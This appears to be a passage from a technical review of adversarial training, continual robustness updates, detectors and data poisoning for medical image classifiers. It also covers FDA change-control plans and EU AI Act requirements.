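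On the retinal images, adversarial training loses 10.3 points of accuracy on good images and gains 33.2 on degraded ones. By a rough calculation, it therefore raises overall accuracy when more than about 24% of images are as badly degraded as those in the test. For colon tissue, the threshold is about 37%. A clinic with an old camera and hurried staff might exceed the threshold, but a well-run department probably would not, and it could also retake the poor images.

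## Whether adversarial training can run continuously

If a team repeats adversarial training whenever a new attack appears, it has to measure the effect on diagnosis each time instead of just once, and small losses in diagnostic accuracy can add up.

"Continuous" adversarial training can mean three things. Computing fresh altered images at every training step is routine because standard adversarial training already does this, though it requires extra gradient passes. Retraining a finished network in repeated rounds before release, each time against newly computed attacks, is a research procedure that has been tried in at least one medical study. Updating a classifier already in clinical use is not routine, and a search found experiments with such updates on everyday photographs but none on medical images.

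### Five rounds against universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that fools a classifier on most images. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto retrained Inception v3 networks against such patterns in repeated rounds of four steps each. The networks classified seven kinds of skin lesion, four conditions on retinal cross-sections (OCT), and pneumonia on chest X-rays.

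1. The team computed ten universal patterns against the current network.
2. It added one of the ten, chosen at random, to each image in half of the training set and left the other half unaltered.
3. It fine-tuned the network on this mixture for five epochs.
4. It computed a new pattern against the updated network and measured the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted diagnosis changes when the pattern is added.

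The patterns had a limit on Euclidean distance equivalent to changing every pixel by about 3/255 for retinal images, 5/255 for X-rays and 7/255 for skin photographs. The table shows the fooling rate before retraining and after five rounds.

| Images | Before | After five rounds | Main remaining effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | 70.2% | 13.1% | About 40% of healthy retinas classified as diabetic macular edema |
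| Chest X-ray | 81.7% | 46.7% | Most images classified as normal |
| Skin | 92.2% | 82.1% | Most images classified as melanoma |

The retinal result is an improvement, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Healthy retinas made up a quarter of the test set, and the network still misread 40% of them as diseased. These false alarms account for about 10 of the remaining 13 points.

The X-ray result is weaker than it looks. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, so a network that called every attacked image normal would change about half of its answers, which is close to the fooling rate of 46.7%. On skin photographs, the most common wrong diagnosis was actinic keratosis (a precancerous lesion) in the third round, benign keratosis in the fourth and melanoma in the fifth. Each round seems to have fixed one weakness while the next pattern exploited another.

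Retraining worked better against targeted patterns, which push every image towards one chosen diagnosis. Their success rate fell from about 95% to about 25% on retinal images and 50% on X-rays, which is how often the networks give the chosen diagnosis without any attack. On skin photographs it fell to about 30%, against a baseline of about 10%, and the network still classified 30% of harmless moles as melanoma. The targeted X-ray and skin patterns were only half as strong as the untargeted ones, which may explain some of the difference.

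All these tests used universal patterns. They do not show how the retrained networks would perform against PGD, which is usually a stronger attack.

### When a new attack calls for new training

Hirano's team trained against the same kind of attack in every round, whereas continual adversarial training exposes a network to different attacks in sequence. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, then Square Attack, then an attack that changes only a few pixels. The network became less robust to the earlier attacks as training continued. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports the same result for every order of attacks it tested, and robustness fell most when training moved from difficult attacks to easy ones. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*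 (2025), fine-tuning against individual attacks lowered the sum of the robust accuracies.

A network fine-tuned on only the newest altered images can forget what it learned about older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the new images, and nothing in that loss preserves the earlier learning.

Some of the attacks in these sequences are new only in how they search for adversarial images. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack can all search the same set of images, those within a per-pixel limit, but some search it better than others. A network that resists every change up to 4/255 resists all three within that limit. If a new search method breaks a classifier within its stated limit, the earlier estimate of robust accuracy was too high, and the developer needs a stronger attack in training. An attack that warps the image or shifts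 its colours, however, can produce images outside the per-pixel limit, which the earlier training never covered.

### Four kinds of change, one after another

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They first trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 for 100 epochs against changes with a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per pixel if spread evenly. They then added three more attacks one at a time and fine-tuned the model for ten epochs after adding each one. The first, StAdv, warps the image by moving pixels slightly, the second changes each pixel by up to 8/255, and the third, ReColor, shifts the colours. The table shows accuracy when each update trained only on the newest attack.

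| Newest attack | Unaltered | Euclidean | Warping | Per-pixel | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Warping | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Per-pixel | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Colour shift | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

The network learned to resist warping but lost almost all of that resistance over the next two updates. Its resistance to Euclidean changes dropped when it learned warping and returned when it learned per-pixel changes, probably because Euclidean and per-pixel attacks alter images in similar ways. Accuracy on unaltered images recovered from 80.9% to 90.4% over the two updates after warping, so a hospital that tracked only this figure would see steady improvement and miss the lost resistance to warping.

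Dai's team reduced forgetting in two ways. One was to keep training on the earlier attacks along with the new one, choosing the attacks that cause the most errors more often. The other was a penalty based on a theorem about two attacks. If 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ are the network's average losses under each attack, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le M\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

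Here C₁(x_i) and C₂(x_i) are the sets of images that each attack can make from image x_i, and h gives the raw class scores. M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network must perform about equally well against both.

The penalty therefore adds to the training loss the largest distance the current attack can move the scores. It resembles the second term of TRADES but uses Euclidean distance between raw scores instead of the KL divergence. A developer cannot compute the theorem's term for an undiscovered attack, but limiting the term for the known attack helped in practice. With the penalty, a network trained only against Euclidean changes kept 48.2% accuracy under warping, compared with 2.1% without it. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4%.

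The next table compares ways of adding the fourth attack. In the third column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Method | Unaltered | All four attacks | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Fine-tune on a mix of old and new | 86.6% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| The same mix with the penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
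| Fine-tune on the strongest of the four for each image | 83.6% | 36.0% | 8.5 |
| Retrain from scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Retrain from scratch, strongest of the four for each image | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Fine-tuning with the mix and the penalty came within 2.5 points of the best full retraining in about a twentieth of the time, not counting the earlier training. The whole sequence took 26.9 hours. The result also depended on the dataset, and retraining from scratch did better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, many more than most hospitals have for one diagnosis, so it is uncertain how well fine-tuning would work on medical images.

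### Separate parts for separate attacks

Wang, Wang and Qian tried to prevent forgetting by changing the network's structure. They froze a large pre-trained model and added small trainable modules, called experts, which correct its internal features. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that selects which experts to use. At diagnosis, another small network selects the router. Their method has about 58,000 parameters to train, compared with 82 million or more for the other methods they tested.

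After training on ImageNet against five attacks in turn, the system had 70.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 68.5% under AutoAttack. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024), which replays stored adversarial examples and keeps the new model's answers close to the old one's, scored 61.0% and 59.4% in the same comparison.

The robust figures are suspiciously close to the clean ones. The system also did slightly better under AutoAttack than under PGD (67.4%), although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. This may be because the attacks did not work properly against the routing step. An attack designed to make the system choose the wrong router would be a better test.

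The design stores only the mean and spread of the features from earlier training, so nobody has to keep old images for replay. This helps with hospital data, because a company that trained on several hospitals' scans may no longer be allowed to keep them.

### From a new attack to a new release

No published medical system appears to run a full update cycle. Based on the experiments above, a developer would need at least these steps.

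1. It reproduces the new attack and runs it on held-out scans to see how much accuracy the deployed classifier loses.
2. It decides whether the attack is a better search within the existing budget or a new kind of change.
3. It retrains a copy of the classifier on altered images from the new attack and every earlier one. The deployed version stays in use, with extra checks if the attack is serious.
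4. It tests the copy on unaltered scans, disease by disease, and under every attack on the list, including some that it kept out of training.
5. It checks whether the change falls within what the regulator has already authorised.
6. It releases the copy to a few sites first, monitors the results and keeps the old version ready in case of problems.

Computing time is probably the smallest obstacle. Each of Dai's updates took only a few hours, and a hospital fine-tuning on a few thousand scans would process far fewer images. Testing takes longer because it needs reliably diagnosed scans that were held out of training.

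The loss of accuracy on unaltered scans is harder to control because it can build up slowly. Suppose a classifier starts with a sensitivity of 90% and loses one point with each update. On 500 diseased test scans, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the drop from a single update could be mistaken for chance variation. After five updates, the classifier would miss 15 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10. The developer should compare each new version with the originally validated one as well as the previous one. The developer also needs new test scans from time to time, because repeatedly using the same scans to choose between versions makes the results too optimistic.

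### Few labels and untrusted data

Adversarial training does not always need new labels. A developer who can reproduce the attack can apply it to scans that already have a diagnosis, and each altered copy keeps the original label. Labels become scarce when the developer has only a few suspicious scans and does not know how the attacker made them. Specialists then have to diagnose each one, perhaps without the original image.

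*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for this situation. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network that learns to classify altered images. A small third network sets how much weight each of the two gets. The second network receives only ten labelled examples per class for each new attack.

On CIFAR-10, the system's average accuracy over all attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% after the first attack to 78.2% after the ninth. A version with no limit on examples or memory ended at 95.2%, so most of the decline came from those limits. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the system scored 88.1% on unaltered images, close to the undefended classifier's 89.8%.

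These tests assume that the attacker knows the original classifier's design and training data but not the defence, so the reported accuracies do not cover an adaptive attack on all three networks. Even ten examples per class would be hard to collect in medicine. A classifier for 14 diseases would need about 140 confirmed altered scans for each new attack, and not even one has been clearly documented in health care.

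Collecting suspicious scans for training also creates a new risk, because a hospital that trains on outside scans gives an evasion attacker a way to change the model itself. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, studied poisoned data in systems that learn in stages. Earlier research had mostly looked at attacks that make a network forget, but Kluss and Bunzel looked at attacks that also stop it from learning something later. They gave the example of a cancer detector that must add newly discovered types of cancer.

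In the simplest of Kluss and Bunzel's six attacks, the attacker gives images from the current update the label of a class that the network will learn later. When the correct images of that class arrive, the network has already linked the label to the wrong pictures. Other versions use PGD to alter the images so that the network later confuses two classes. A check of the later data would find nothing wrong, because the damage came from an earlier update. Kluss and Bunzel ran more than 4,480 simulations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 against three common continual learning methods, and concluded that all three are highly vulnerable. Their networks learned new classes rather than new attacks, so the size of the risk for adversarial training is unknown.

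The safest approach is for the developer to study suspicious scans without training on them, work out the attack, and then apply it to its own verified scans. The hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed would also help.

### Updating a detector

A hospital could leave the diagnostic classifier alone and update a separate program that looks for altered scans. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) presents such a defence for medical images. The defence first compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine detail that attacks exploit. A detector specific to the predicted diagnosis then examines the classifier's internal features. The team adversarially trained the detectors, using PGD attacks designed to fool them.

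The approach relies on an attacker being able to imitate a normal scan much more easily in the network's late layers than in its early ones. When Yao's team used an attack of about 4/255 to increase a ResNet-50's internal values on retinal photographs, the average value rose by 7% in an early layer and by 481% in the layer just before the output.

Against attacks designed to imitate normal features with perturbations of about 16/255, an older detector had an AUROC of 0.052 or less, so it rated altered scans as more normal than real ones. The new detectors scored about 0.99, and 1.00 when combined with compression. A perfect score against every attack needs independent testing, especially at a perturbation budget this large.

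Updating a detector changes which scans trigger a warning but leaves the validated classifier's parameters unchanged. This avoids some of the slow loss of diagnostic accuracy. But the hospital would still have to measure false alarms after each update, and the detector could forget earlier attacks, as a classifier can.

### What US rules allow

In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance permission for certain updates to an AI device by submitting a plan for future changes with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes this process. The current version dates from August 2025, and the Federal Register's notice of the same title (2024) announced the first final version on December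 4, 2024.

The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Healthcare Dive reports that, under the 2024 version, the changes should be specific and the manufacturer must be able to verify them. The manufacturer should also state whether an update will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals. According to National Law Review, the 2024 guidance covers both manual updates and automatic ones, which it calls continuous learning.

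Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer must carry out the updates exactly as the plan specifies. A change that the plan does not list, or that fails the plan's tests, needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding.

A promise to "retrain against new attacks" would probably be too vague for such a plan. The plan could instead specify retraining against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, found by any search method. It could also require that sensitivity for each disease stay within a stated margin of the originally authorised version's, and that accuracy under each earlier attack not fall. Retraining against a stronger search within that limit would then fit the plan, but retraining against a warping attack would fit only if the manufacturer had listed warping in advance. Automatic updates may be possible in principle, but they would remove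 the human check that guards against poisoned data.

In the US, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities after a device is on sale, if the device contains software and can connect to the internet. They must release patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance for devices explains what to include in an application. The statute does not mention adversarial examples, so it is unclear when a classifier's weakness to a new evasion attack would count as a vulnerability that the manufacturer must patch.

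### What EU rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit, requiring high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. It lists adversarial examples, or "model evasion", and data poisoning among the attacks that developers must address with suitable technical measures where appropriate. It does not require adversarial training or set a minimum robust accuracy.

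The same article requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data used for later learning. This could happen if a hospital used the classifier's own diagnoses as labels for the next update. Article 43 has a provision similar to the FDA's plan. Changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not trigger a new assessment under the Act. The EU's separate rules for medical devices still apply.

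These duties do not yet bind makers of diagnostic software. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety certification, including most diagnostic software.

Dai's team allows a grace period after each new attack, when the defender may have weaker protection while it updates the model. On CIFAR-10, retraining took about three hours. For a hospital, the delay would depend mainly on testing and, if the change falls outside an authorised plan, on the regulator's review. Until the new version is ready, radiologists may have to read the affected scans without relying on the classifier.
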